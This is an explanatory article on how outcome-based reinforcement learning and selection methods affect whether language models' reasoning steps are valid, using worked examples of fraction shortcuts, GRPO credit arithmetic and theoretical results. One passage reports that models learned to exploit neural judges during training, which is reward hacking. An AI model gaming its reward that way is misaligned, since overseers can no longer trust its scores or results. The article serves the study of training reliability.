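# How training processes shape the reliability of learned AI reasoning

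## What reliable reasoning means and how models are trained to reason

Large language models are programs that produce text. Since 2024, developers have trained the leading models to work through hard problems in writing before giving an answer. This writing is called the model's chain of thought. The practice has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Most of the training scores only the end result, such as whether the final number matches an answer key or whether a program passes its tests, and not the steps in between. Whether this training also makes the steps sound is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "reliable" means.

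### Four meanings of "reliable"

People use "reliable" to mean at least four things about reasoning. *Consistency* means the system gives the right answer every time someone asks the same question. *Validity* means the steps it writes support its answers. *Generality* means it stays right on problems unlike those it trained on. *Calibration* means its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it labels "80% sure" are correct.

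Reducing 16/64 to lowest terms shows how these properties differ. The sound method is to divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4. Striking out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath also gives 1/4. A system that always strikes out the shared digit gets this question right every time, so it is consistent, but the step it relies on is invalid. The trick also works on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but on 12/24 it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, so it lacks generality. If the system also says it is "99% sure" of every answer, it lacks calibration.

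A system might look for the greatest common divisor in every fraction but make a division error one time in three. Its right answers would all rest on valid steps, and it would do as well on unfamiliar fractions as on familiar ones, but it would be inconsistent. Another program could reduce every fraction correctly by some hidden routine and then print a paragraph about striking out sixes. Its answers would be dependable, but the paragraph would be worthless as an account of how it reached them. A system that picks at random from four options and reports 25% confidence is well calibrated but not reliable in any other way.

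A *false positive* is an attempt whose correct final answer depends on an invalid step, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. A *shortcut* is a rule that fits the training data but does not solve the task in general. Striking out shared digits would be a shortcut for a model trained only on the four fractions where it gives the right answer.

Consistency may be all a user needs when a question has an answer key. But if nobody has answered the question yet, the user can judge the model's answer only by its reasoning steps and stated confidence.

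### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model takes a piece of text, cut into *tokens* (words or fragments of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If $x$ is the question and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

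$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a vast body of existing text and adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model on which it built its reasoning systems. Those tokens came from web pages and e-books and included much mathematics and code, so the model had already been trained on many worked solutions before anyone set out to teach it reasoning. Pretraining does not sort good solutions from bad ones, so a forum post with a botched derivation trains the model towards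 similar mistakes.

*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same next-token objective to a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case worked solutions. Every token in an example is a target, so this stage trains the model on each step directly, by imitation. The weakness of this method is that the model can learn only what the examples contain. DeepSeek's researchers argue that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn, and they note that errors in the examples can carry over to the model.

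In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example solutions. A *verifier*, which is a program or another model, scores the attempts by deciding whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. One complete attempt, including reasoning and answer, is a *rollout*. The *starting model* is the model before this stage of training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the verifier may compare final answers or symbolic forms for mathematics and run tests for code. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final answer or result, while a *process reward* is a score for an individual reasoning step. When an automatic check produces the outcome rewards, the method is called *reinforcement learning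 with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

### Two routes by which training reaches an inference

A model can make an inference in two places, and training affects them differently. The first is inside the network, as it computes the next token. Given "64 ÷ 16 =", for example, the network's layers compute a high probability for "4". The second is in the text the model generates. It can write "16 × 4 = 64", which then becomes part of its input for later tokens.

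Inside the network, *backpropagation* applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to find how a tiny change in each weight would alter the probability of the target token. It also gives a specific correction for each intermediate quantity. If one layer's contribution pushed the answer towards "5", the derivative shows by how much and in which direction to change that contribution.

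No such derivative runs back from the final verdict to a step written as text. The software drew the words "strike out the sixes" from a probability distribution, and the words are either there or absent; there is no such thing as nudging them by a thousandth and watching the result move. The verifier is no help either, since a program that returns 1 or 0 has no useful slope. What training can do is change how probable the words are. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average reward over all the rollouts the model might produce for question $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward of rollout $y$. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the average reward works out as

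$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\big(R(y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the *policy gradient* ("policy" is the older name for whatever chooses the actions, here the model). The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the current rollout. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

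Both routes appear in the formula. Backpropagation computes the terms under the sum, each of which is the direction in weight space that makes one sampled token more probable given the text before it. It also reaches the network's computations at earlier positions, because later tokens depend on them, but it treats the sampled tokens as fixed. The reward is a single multiplier in front of the sum, so a rollout of ten thousand tokens gets one number, and the formula has no term for an error on a particular line, such as line 40.

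### Eight attempts at one fraction

In practice the trainer has to pick a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict, from each partly written reply, how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's researchers found this expensive in memory. They also thought it ill suited to long chains of thought, in which the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, replaced the second network with a comparison inside a group. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples $G$ rollouts of the same question, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each rollout the *advantage*

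$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full method also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither matters for the arithmetic here.

Suppose a weak starting model generates eight rollouts for simplifying 16/64, each of which begins by naming its method. One strikes out the sixes and gets 1/4. Four try to divide the top and bottom by 16; one of them gets 1/4 and three make mistakes along the way. The other three subtract the same number from the top and bottom and get a wrong answer. Two of the eight answers are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. With $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

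GRPO hands that number to every token in the rollout. The words "strike out the sixes" get +1.73, exactly as much as the words of the one sound solution. The three rollouts that chose the right method and then slipped get −0.58 throughout, including on the sentence in which they chose the right method. Adding up the pushes on the opening choice of method gives this:

| Method named at the start | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Net push on the choice |
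|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out the sixes | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Divide top and bottom by 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Subtract the same number | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |

On this one problem, then, training favours the howler over the valid method, because for this model the howler succeeds more often.

The example is contrived, but the rule behind it is general. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on a question equals the average direction that favours the correct rollouts minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones, with the difference scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Anything the two averages share cancels out, leaving only what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. That is good reasoning often enough for such a blunt method to work.

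The same result implies that the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. If all eight attempts use the invalid step and return 1/4, the standard deviation is zero and the reward produces no update, so training on this question can no longer remove the step. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics collection, and estimated that 44% of groups of eight are all correct or all incorrect. That figure depends on the model whose success rates were recorded, so it will differ for other models.

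The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also increases the advantages when nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the deviation is then small. A single success among eight attempts gets +2.65 per token rather than +1.73, even if that success was luck. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and another, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Both still give every token of a rollout the same advantage.

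### Who gets the credit

This difficulty is called *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which steps of a rollout are responsible for its result. It gets harder as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Rollouts routinely exceed 100,000 tokens when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns. Zhang calls a uniform advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

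*OPPO* (2026), a paper on token-level credit, defines the proper advantage of a token as the change it makes in the expected reward, which is the chance of success just after the token minus the chance just before it. Summed over the whole rollout, these changes equal the final reward minus the initial chance of success. A token that doesn't change the chance of success gets no credit, while one that introduces a fatal error receives the full penalty for it. The main difficulty is estimating these chances. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proposes keeping GRPO's total credit for the rollout and dividing it among the tokens according to how strongly each influences the model's final answer.

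Even perfect credit assignment can reward an invalid step, as the fraction shows. Before the model writes anything, its chance of success is 0.25. Once it has written "strike out the sixes", the chance is close to 1, so the ideal credit for those words is about +0.75. If it instead commits to dividing by 16, which succeeds in one of four tries, the chance is still 0.25 and the credit is zero. Finer credit assignment gives the same result as the cruder method with less noise, because both score a step by its effect on the final answer. One remedy is to train on other problems. Striking out digits gets no reward on 12/24, and a varied enough training set will make the habit reduce the model's overall reward. The alternative is a process reward, which *DeepSeekMath* already reports testing alongside the outcome version.

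### The recipe that became standard

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed how much reasoning ability outcome rewards alone could produce, and the company published the method in unusual detail. For the purest version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. DeepSeek instructed the model to give its reasoning and then its answer in marked sections, but did not constrain what the reasoning contained.

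The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for following the required format. For the 26,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the model's answer with the reference and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A compiler and test cases checked the code. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the mathematics set because their correctness is hard to determine, so this method could not score the tasks in which the reasoning steps are themselves the answer. DeepSeek also did not use trained neural networks to judge outcomes or steps on reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Raising the score without doing the task better is known as *reward hacking*.

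DeepSeek reported the result as *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, R1-Zero's average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Another measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single question with success chance $p$ and independent attempts, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so the weak model above, right one time in four, has a pass@8 of 90%. Pass@1 and pass@k can give very different impressions of the same system, and neither involves reading the reasoning steps. An average pass@1 of 78% also doesn't distinguish a model that solves every problem about four times in five from one that solves four-fifths of the problems every time, though measures built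 on repeated trials can.

As training went on, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer and began to include checking, backtracking and trying other approaches, although the training did not directly reward any of these. This is the paper's best evidence that rewarding answers can also improve reasoning. The text was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company added training stages for DeepSeek-R1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand tidied examples, ran reinforcement learning again, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only those with correct results. It then fine-tuned on these and about 200,000 other samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first of these stages lowered pass@1 on the same examination to 59.0%, but the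 finished model reached 79.8%.

Annotators and a second model tidied DeepSeek's examples by rewriting them in a conversational first person, because users find that style more engaging. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and they attribute the vivid reasoning patterns mainly to heuristics they engineered. The tone of a chain of thought is therefore partly a product decision and a poor guide to whether its steps are valid.

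The approach spread quickly, and by July 2026 Bay and Yearick called GRPO the workhorse of reasoning training with verifiable rewards. It is much harder to find out what the leading developers do now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought, and that the models thereby learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Its training section does not specify the reward, the verifier, the number of rollouts or whether individual steps receive scores. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text, mathematical data, and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data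 as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Outsiders studying how a reward affects the steps of an argument therefore have to work mostly from published recipes such as DeepSeek's, and they can only infer how far their findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

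## A small model in which the reward's effect on each step can be calculated

The eight attempts at 16/64 showed a reward pushing a model towards an invalid step, but they covered only one question and one update. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out the average effect of rewarding final answers over a whole course of training. To calculate this exactly, they replaced the language model with a much simpler model.

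### A menu of operations

In this simplified setting, reasoning is a sequence of $S$ choices. At each step the model picks from a fixed set of operations, each of which reads the text so far and writes one token. In long addition, for example, an operation might add the next two digits and the carry. After the last step, a verifier accepts or rejects the result. One sequence of operations, the target, passes on every prompt, though other sequences may pass on some prompts.

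The calculation depends on several assumptions. Training changes how often the model picks each operation, but it can't change what an operation does or add new ones. Every chain has the same length. The model has a separate set of probabilities for each step, and these don't depend on what it has already written, so an intermediate result can't affect which operation it picks next. No two operations write the same token at the same point, so the text always shows which one the model picked. Training uses only successful rollouts, with no penalty for moving far from the starting model.

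Barzilai and colleagues then define the *task-advantage ratio* of operation $j$ at step $s$ ("task" is their word for an operation):

$$\rho_{s,j}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid j\text{ chosen at step }s)}{P(\text{success}\mid j\text{ not chosen at step }s)}$$

For example, in the eight attempts at 16/64, striking out the sixes succeeded the one time it was tried, while the other seven attempts produced one success. The ratio for striking out the sixes is therefore 1 divided by 1/7, or 7. Dividing by 16 succeeded once in four attempts, and the other four attempts also produced one success, so its ratio is 1. Subtracting the same number never succeeded, so its ratio is 0.

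The model stores a score for each operation at each step, and a higher score means a higher probability. The main theorem gives the average change in that score from one update:

$$\eta\gamma^2\;P(j\mid\text{success})\;\big(1-P(j)\big)\;\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\Big)$$

The constants $\eta$ (the learning rate) and $\gamma$ (how sharply scores translate into probabilities) only set the size of the update. $P(j\mid\text{success})$ is the share of successful rollouts that used the operation, so one that rarely appears in a success gets little reinforcement. $1-P(j)$ is the room left for improvement, and it shrinks to nothing as the model comes to choose the operation every time. The last factor sets the direction. It is positive when the ratio is above 1, zero when the ratio is exactly 1 and negative when the ratio is below 1. (At a ratio of 0 the change is $-\eta\gamma^2P(j)$.)

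The proof includes a simpler form of the same expression, $\eta\gamma^2\,[P(j\mid\text{success})-P(j)]$. An operation gains if it is more common among the successes than among all attempts. For the three methods in the fraction example, the differences are +3/8, 0 and −3/8, which matches the pattern GRPO produced from the same eight attempts.

### Two steps, worked through

The ratio depends on what the model does at its other steps, so the same operation can be an advantage for one starting model and a handicap for another. Barzilai and colleagues show this with an example of two steps and two operations. The prompt is the number 1 or the number 2, with equal probability. One operation writes "1" and the other writes "2", whatever came before. The verifier accepts "1, 1" for either prompt, and "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Writing "1" twice is therefore the right procedure, writing "2"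 twice works half the time, and a mixture never works.

Suppose the starting model picks the right operation, writing "1", with probability $p$ at each step. After a right first choice it succeeds if the second choice is also right, which has probability $p$. After a wrong first choice it needs a second wrong one, with probability $1-p$, and a prompt of 1, with probability 1/2, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The sums for the second step are the same. The ratio for the right operation is

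$$\rho=\frac{p}{(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when $p$ is greater than 1/3. Above that threshold each update raises $p$, which raises the ratio further, and the model ends up succeeding every time. Below it each update lowers $p$, and the model settles on writing "2" twice, with 50% success. The proof assumes batches large enough for chance to average out, and a simulation with batches of 256 also split at 1/3.

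| | $p=1/4$ | $p=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Success after a right first choice | 25% | 50% |
| Success after a wrong first choice | 37.5% | 25% |
| Task-advantage ratio | 2/3 | 2 |
| Overall success before training | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Successes that used the right procedure | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| $p$ after one update with $\eta=\gamma=1$ | 22.5% | 58.3% |
| Success at the end of training | 50% | 100% |

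The two starting models differ by only three percentage points in overall success, so a developer who compared their pass@1 would have little reason to expect such different results. Watching accuracy during training wouldn't help at first either, because it rises in both cases. Overall success is $p^2+(1-p)^2/2$, which is lowest at $p=1/3$, so training lowers $p$ if it starts below $1/3$ and raises it if it starts above. From $p=1/4$, the first update raises accuracy from 34.4% to 35.1% while making the right procedure less likely.

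The threshold depends on how much each prompt counts. At $p=1/4$ the model succeeds on prompt 1 in 62.5% of attempts and on prompt 2 in 6.25%, so ten of every eleven successes come from prompt 1, where nine successes in ten use the wrong procedure. The proof pools all these successes, but the paper describes the model retrying each prompt until it passes, which would give the two prompts equal weight. Every success on prompt 2 uses the right procedure, and a short calculation shows that with equal weights this is enough to push $p$ upwards from any starting value, so there is no threshold. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the harder prompt more weight, though not as much as retrying does, and with very large groups it moves the threshold to 1/4. The figure of 1/3 therefore applies to one weighting of the prompts, and a developer who changes the weighting can change which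 procedure the model learns.

### Parity, and problems where each step helps

For longer chains, Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the target if the right operation has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step, for some positive margin $\alpha$, and every other operation has a ratio below 1. These conditions must hold at the start and also for any later set of probabilities that favours each right operation at least as much. Up to a constant, the number of updates needed is then at most

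$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{S^2\log(S/m)}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the smaller of two numbers, the failure rate the developer will tolerate and the lowest probability that the starting model gives to any right operation. The bound grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. It also grows with the inverse square of $m$, so a skill that the starting model almost never uses is expensive to strengthen.

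The size of the margin depends on the problem. *Parity* is a standard example of a problem with almost no margin. The prompt is a row of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of some hidden subset of them. The model goes through the row and either multiplies each number into a running product or skips it. Its final product is always correct if it picks exactly the hidden subset, but with one or more wrong choices it is correct on exactly half of all prompts.

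If a model makes every choice at random, a right choice at one position matters only when the other $d-1$ choices are also right, which has probability $1/2^{d-1}$. The chance of success is therefore $\tfrac12(1+1/2^{d-1})$ after a right choice and $\tfrac12$ after a wrong one, so the margin is $\alpha=1/2^{d-1}$. The ratio of these two chances is 1.25 for three numbers. For twenty, it is about 1.000002, and the factor $1+1/\alpha$ in the bound exceeds half a million. The model is still rewarded on about half its attempts, but the rewards contain almost no information about which choices were right.

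Barzilai and colleagues think parity is a poor guide to ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a correct answer. For these problems, they assume that each wrong step $s$ multiplies the chance of passing by a recovery factor $\lambda_s$ between 0 and 1. The ratio for the right operation is then $1/\lambda_s$, however long the chain is. If the model recovers from half its errors, the ratio is 2 and the margin is 1. The margin no longer shrinks with length, so the bound on training time grows roughly as $S^2$.

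A drawback of this result is that the better a model is at recovering from bad steps, the weaker the pressure on it to stop making them, because they lose it so few rewards. If the recovery factor $\lambda$ is the same at every step, the term $1+1/\alpha$ equals $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 2 for a model that recovers from half its errors, 10 for one that recovers from 90% and 100 for one that recovers from 99%.

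The $S^2$ also covers only the number of updates. For the guarantee to hold, batch size must also grow roughly with the square of the length, and each batch must contain only successful rollouts. Suppose the starting model chooses correctly half the time and recovers from half its errors. Each step then multiplies its chance of success by 0.75, so about one attempt in 315 succeeds over 20 steps, and about one in 1.8 million over 50. Unlike the frequent rewards in parity, which teach almost nothing, rewards on a long chain of this kind are informative, but the model may hardly ever receive them.

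### Enough data, but a bad direction

Other theoretical work seems more optimistic about outcome rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They start with a fixed collection of past attempts, each labelled only with its total reward, and fit a function that gives every step its own reward, choosing the function whose sums best match the totals. It's a bit like working out the price of each dish from restaurant bills that list the dishes but give only the total, which is possible if the bills are varied enough and there are enough of them. A standard learning method can then use the fitted rewards as if someone had scored the steps.

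For this to work, the set of functions being considered must include the true step rewards, and the data must cover the situations that the improved system will encounter. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how often the new system and the old data visit each combination of state and action. They prove that this kind of coverage is enough, so the data need not meet the much stronger condition of covering whole sequences of actions. The difference between the two conditions can be exponential, because many sequences may pass through the same state. The result is less useful for a language model if the state is the entire text so far. Only one sequence of actions leads to any given text, so the two kinds of coverage are the same at the last step.

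The fitted step rewards may also fail to distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. For example, a function that assigns the whole reward to the last step matches the totals perfectly. The theorem is about finding a system with a high total reward, and a system that always reaches the right answer through invalid steps also has a high total reward.

A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), extends the near-equivalence to systems that collect new data as they learn, again under a coverage condition. Without relying on such a condition, it also constructs a family of two-step problems where the near-equivalence fails badly. If $d$ is the number of parameters in the reward function, a learner with step rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best result. With only total rewards, it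 needs a number exponential in $d$. The claim that outcome rewards are "no harder" is therefore true of some classes of problem and false of others, even with only two steps.

A starting model with poor coverage also makes learning take more computation, even if feedback is easy to get. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a starting model's coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the ideal model's probability for any reply exceeds the starting model's. This is roughly the number of replies a developer must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. They prove that an algorithm that explores actively can learn from few reward labels even when the coefficient is enormous. But algorithms in their framework can use the model only by drawing samples from it, and any such algorithm needs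 at least about as many samples as the coefficient, up to a cap set by the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

These results are compatible with the 1/3 threshold because they concern whether the data contain enough information, while the threshold concerns which procedure gradient training favours. At $p=1/4$ the starting model writes "1, 1" once in 16 attempts, so its coverage coefficient for the right procedure is only 16. A few hundred rollouts would almost certainly be enough to show that "1, 1" passes on both prompts and "2, 2" on only one. A learner that fitted a reward function to these data and then looked for the best procedure would choose correctly, but gradient training on pooled successes moves steadily towards the wrong one. Jia and colleagues suspect that any practical gap between outcome and step supervision comes from the algorithms rather than from a shortage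 of information, and the two-step example is a clear case of that.

### How far the model reaches

The simplified model leaves out much of what real systems do. A language model can check an intermediate result, go back and change its method, so its choices depend on what it has written and its chains vary in length. The assumption of a fixed menu is easier to defend if reinforcement learning mainly redistributes skills acquired in pretraining, though researchers still dispute whether it does. Training only on successes matters less than it may seem because, for a single question, GRPO pushes in the same average direction, apart from its limits on each update and its penalty for drift. The directions differ when a batch mixes questions of unequal difficulty, as the two prompts showed.

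Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study an actual transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a single simplified layer. The network is given two separate chains of points joined by arrows, plus a starting point, and must find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Its output has no fixed length, so it can write any number of intermediate points before it reaches an end, and the reward depends only on which end it reaches. Wandering back and forth along the right chain would earn nearly full reward. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads the network to follow the arrows one by one, provided the training set includes enough examples that start near the end of a chain.

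Without such examples, even exponentially long training leaves the network almost unchanged. The cause is similar to the difficulty with parity. An untrained network that starts far from the end will probably jump between the chains along the way, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. A correct first step therefore makes almost no difference to the reward. Near the end, the network has fewer chances to jump, so a correct step has a clear advantage.

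Ran-Milo and colleagues also tried this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, using systems of arithmetic equations that took up to 15 levels of reasoning to solve. After training only on the hardest problems, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10 alone. Including easy problems still helped in a comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. The model trained only on the hardest problems solved more than half of the new ones, so the paper's description of this training as a complete failure to generalize is too strong.

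The researchers used a language model to classify 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. The language model classified 98 of them as first tracing the chain back and then computing forwards, as a sound method would. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce orderly reasoning when the problems are well chosen, but it covers only one kind of problem, and the sample included no incorrect solutions.

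Nobody appears to have measured the task-advantage ratio in a real language model, and Barzilai and colleagues list this as an open problem. Free text has no fixed list of operations, so a researcher would first have to decide which passages count as the same choice. The researcher would then need the success rates of rollouts that make the choice and of rollouts that avoid it, both from the same model at the same stage of training. Earlier work on scoring steps estimates something close to the first rate. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, uses it to estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, and computes the relative change from one step to the next. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) gives each step a percentage score instead of marking it right or wrong. Neither compares a step with the alternatives the model would otherwise have taken,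 and the direction of the update depends on that comparison.

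## Selection by results: filtered samples, evolution strategies and the spread of traits

The reinforcement learning described so far computes a training signal for every token, even if all the tokens in a rollout get the same one. Other methods generate a set of candidates, which may be answers or whole models, score each by its results and keep the best. These methods don't identify which steps produced a good result. They still change how a system reasons, because selecting the best candidates also selects whatever habits they happen to share.

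### Keeping the correct rollouts

In *rejection sampling*, a developer has the model generate many rollouts, throws away those with wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues repeated this process in a loop in *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had been written without seeing the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, their model performed about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. DeepSeek also kept only correct samples for the second round of fine-tuning in DeepSeek-R1.

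Of the eight attempts at 16/64, only the one that struck out the sixes and the one that divided correctly would pass the filter. Striking out digits would make up half of the training examples, up from one attempt in eight. The model would then be trained to imitate every token of both solutions. The three attempts that chose division but made a mistake would be discarded, so training would not directly penalize the valid method for their errors.

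The general rule takes one line of algebra. Suppose a share $p$ of rollouts contains some habit, such as restating the question or skipping a check. Rollouts with the habit succeed with probability $a$ and those without it with probability $b$. After filtering, the habit's share is its share among the correct rollouts:

$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

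Suppose a habit appears in 40% of rollouts, and those rollouts succeed 50% of the time, while the others succeed 45% of the time. Correct rollouts with the habit make up 20% of all attempts and correct rollouts without it 27%, so the habit's share of the filtered sample is 20/47, or 42.6%. If the model reproduces the filtered examples faithfully and the success rates stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of the habit by 10/9. Its share is about 66% after ten rounds and passes 90% after 25.

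Over the ten rounds, accuracy rises only from 47% to 48.3%, which a developer could easily attribute to noise, while the habit spreads by 26 percentage points. If the habit is an unsound step, the reasoning has become much worse even though the benchmark score has risen slightly.

The success rates won't stay fixed, because training changes other things too. If training raised them to 90% and 85%, the gap would still be five points, but each round would multiply the odds by only 1.06. Chance also matters in small rounds. With 100 correct rollouts, the habit's share in the sample has a standard error of about five points, twice the effect of one round of selection.

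### Price's equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation in 1970 that covers this case and many others. The version in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), with its fractions cleared, is:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

The trait $z$ is 1 for a rollout with the habit and 0 for one without it. The fitness $w$ is 1 for a rollout that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, and bars denote averages. The first term on the right measures selection. The second, called transmission, measures how much the trait changes in copying and is zero if the fine-tuned model reproduces its examples exactly. The covariance is $p(1-p)(a-b)=0.4\times0.6\times0.05=0.012$. Dividing by the average success rate of 0.47 gives 0.0255, which is the rise from 40% to 42.6%.

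This quantity is also the habit's share among successes minus its share among all attempts. The same difference sets the average gradient update in the simplified model of Barzilai and colleagues, so filtering and gradient training favour the same habits there, but spread them at different speeds. Filtering multiplies the odds by 10/9 whether the habit starts at 40% or at 1%. In the simplified model with two operations, one gradient step changes the logarithm of the odds about 23 times less at 1% than at 40%. A rare habit, good or bad, therefore spreads more slowly under that kind of gradient training than under filtering, though in practice a small filtered sample may miss it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how RLVR can narrow a model's range of strategies, derives a related rule that the change in a whole rollout's probability is proportional to its current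 probability.

A habit can have a positive covariance with success without helping. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, and the habit affects neither rate. If it turns up in 60% of rollouts on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, it appears in 40% of all rollouts but 52% of the correct ones. A model that learned each kind of problem separately would keep using the habit at the same rate on each, but one that carries habits between problems, as developers want, may start using it more often on the hard ones. GRPO largely avoids this mistake because it compares each rollout only with other rollouts of the same question.

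### Choosing answers and choosing checkpoints

*Best-of-n* selection happens when the model answers and doesn't change its weights. The system generates $n$ candidate answers and a scorer picks one, so the effect on reasoning depends on the scorer. The table shows the effect of two extreme scorers on the habit in the example, assuming that attempts are independent. One scorer picks at random among the correct answers, and the other picks any answer that shows the habit.

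| Procedure | Answers with the habit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 47% |
| One round of filtering | 42.6% | 47.1% |
| Ten rounds of filtering | 65.7% | 48.3% |
| Best of 8, picking a correct answer | 42.5% | 99.4% |
| Best of 8, picking an answer with the habit | 98.3% | 49.9% |

With a perfect check on answers, best-of-n makes nearly every answer correct but leaves the habit almost as common as before. Larger values of $n$ can't raise the habit's share above 42.6%, because the scorer doesn't favor some correct answers over others. Perfect checks exist for some tasks, such as code with a complete set of tests. When the scorer is another model, its bias toward certain styles of reasoning matters as much as its accuracy, and can make a style much more common in the output with little change in accuracy.

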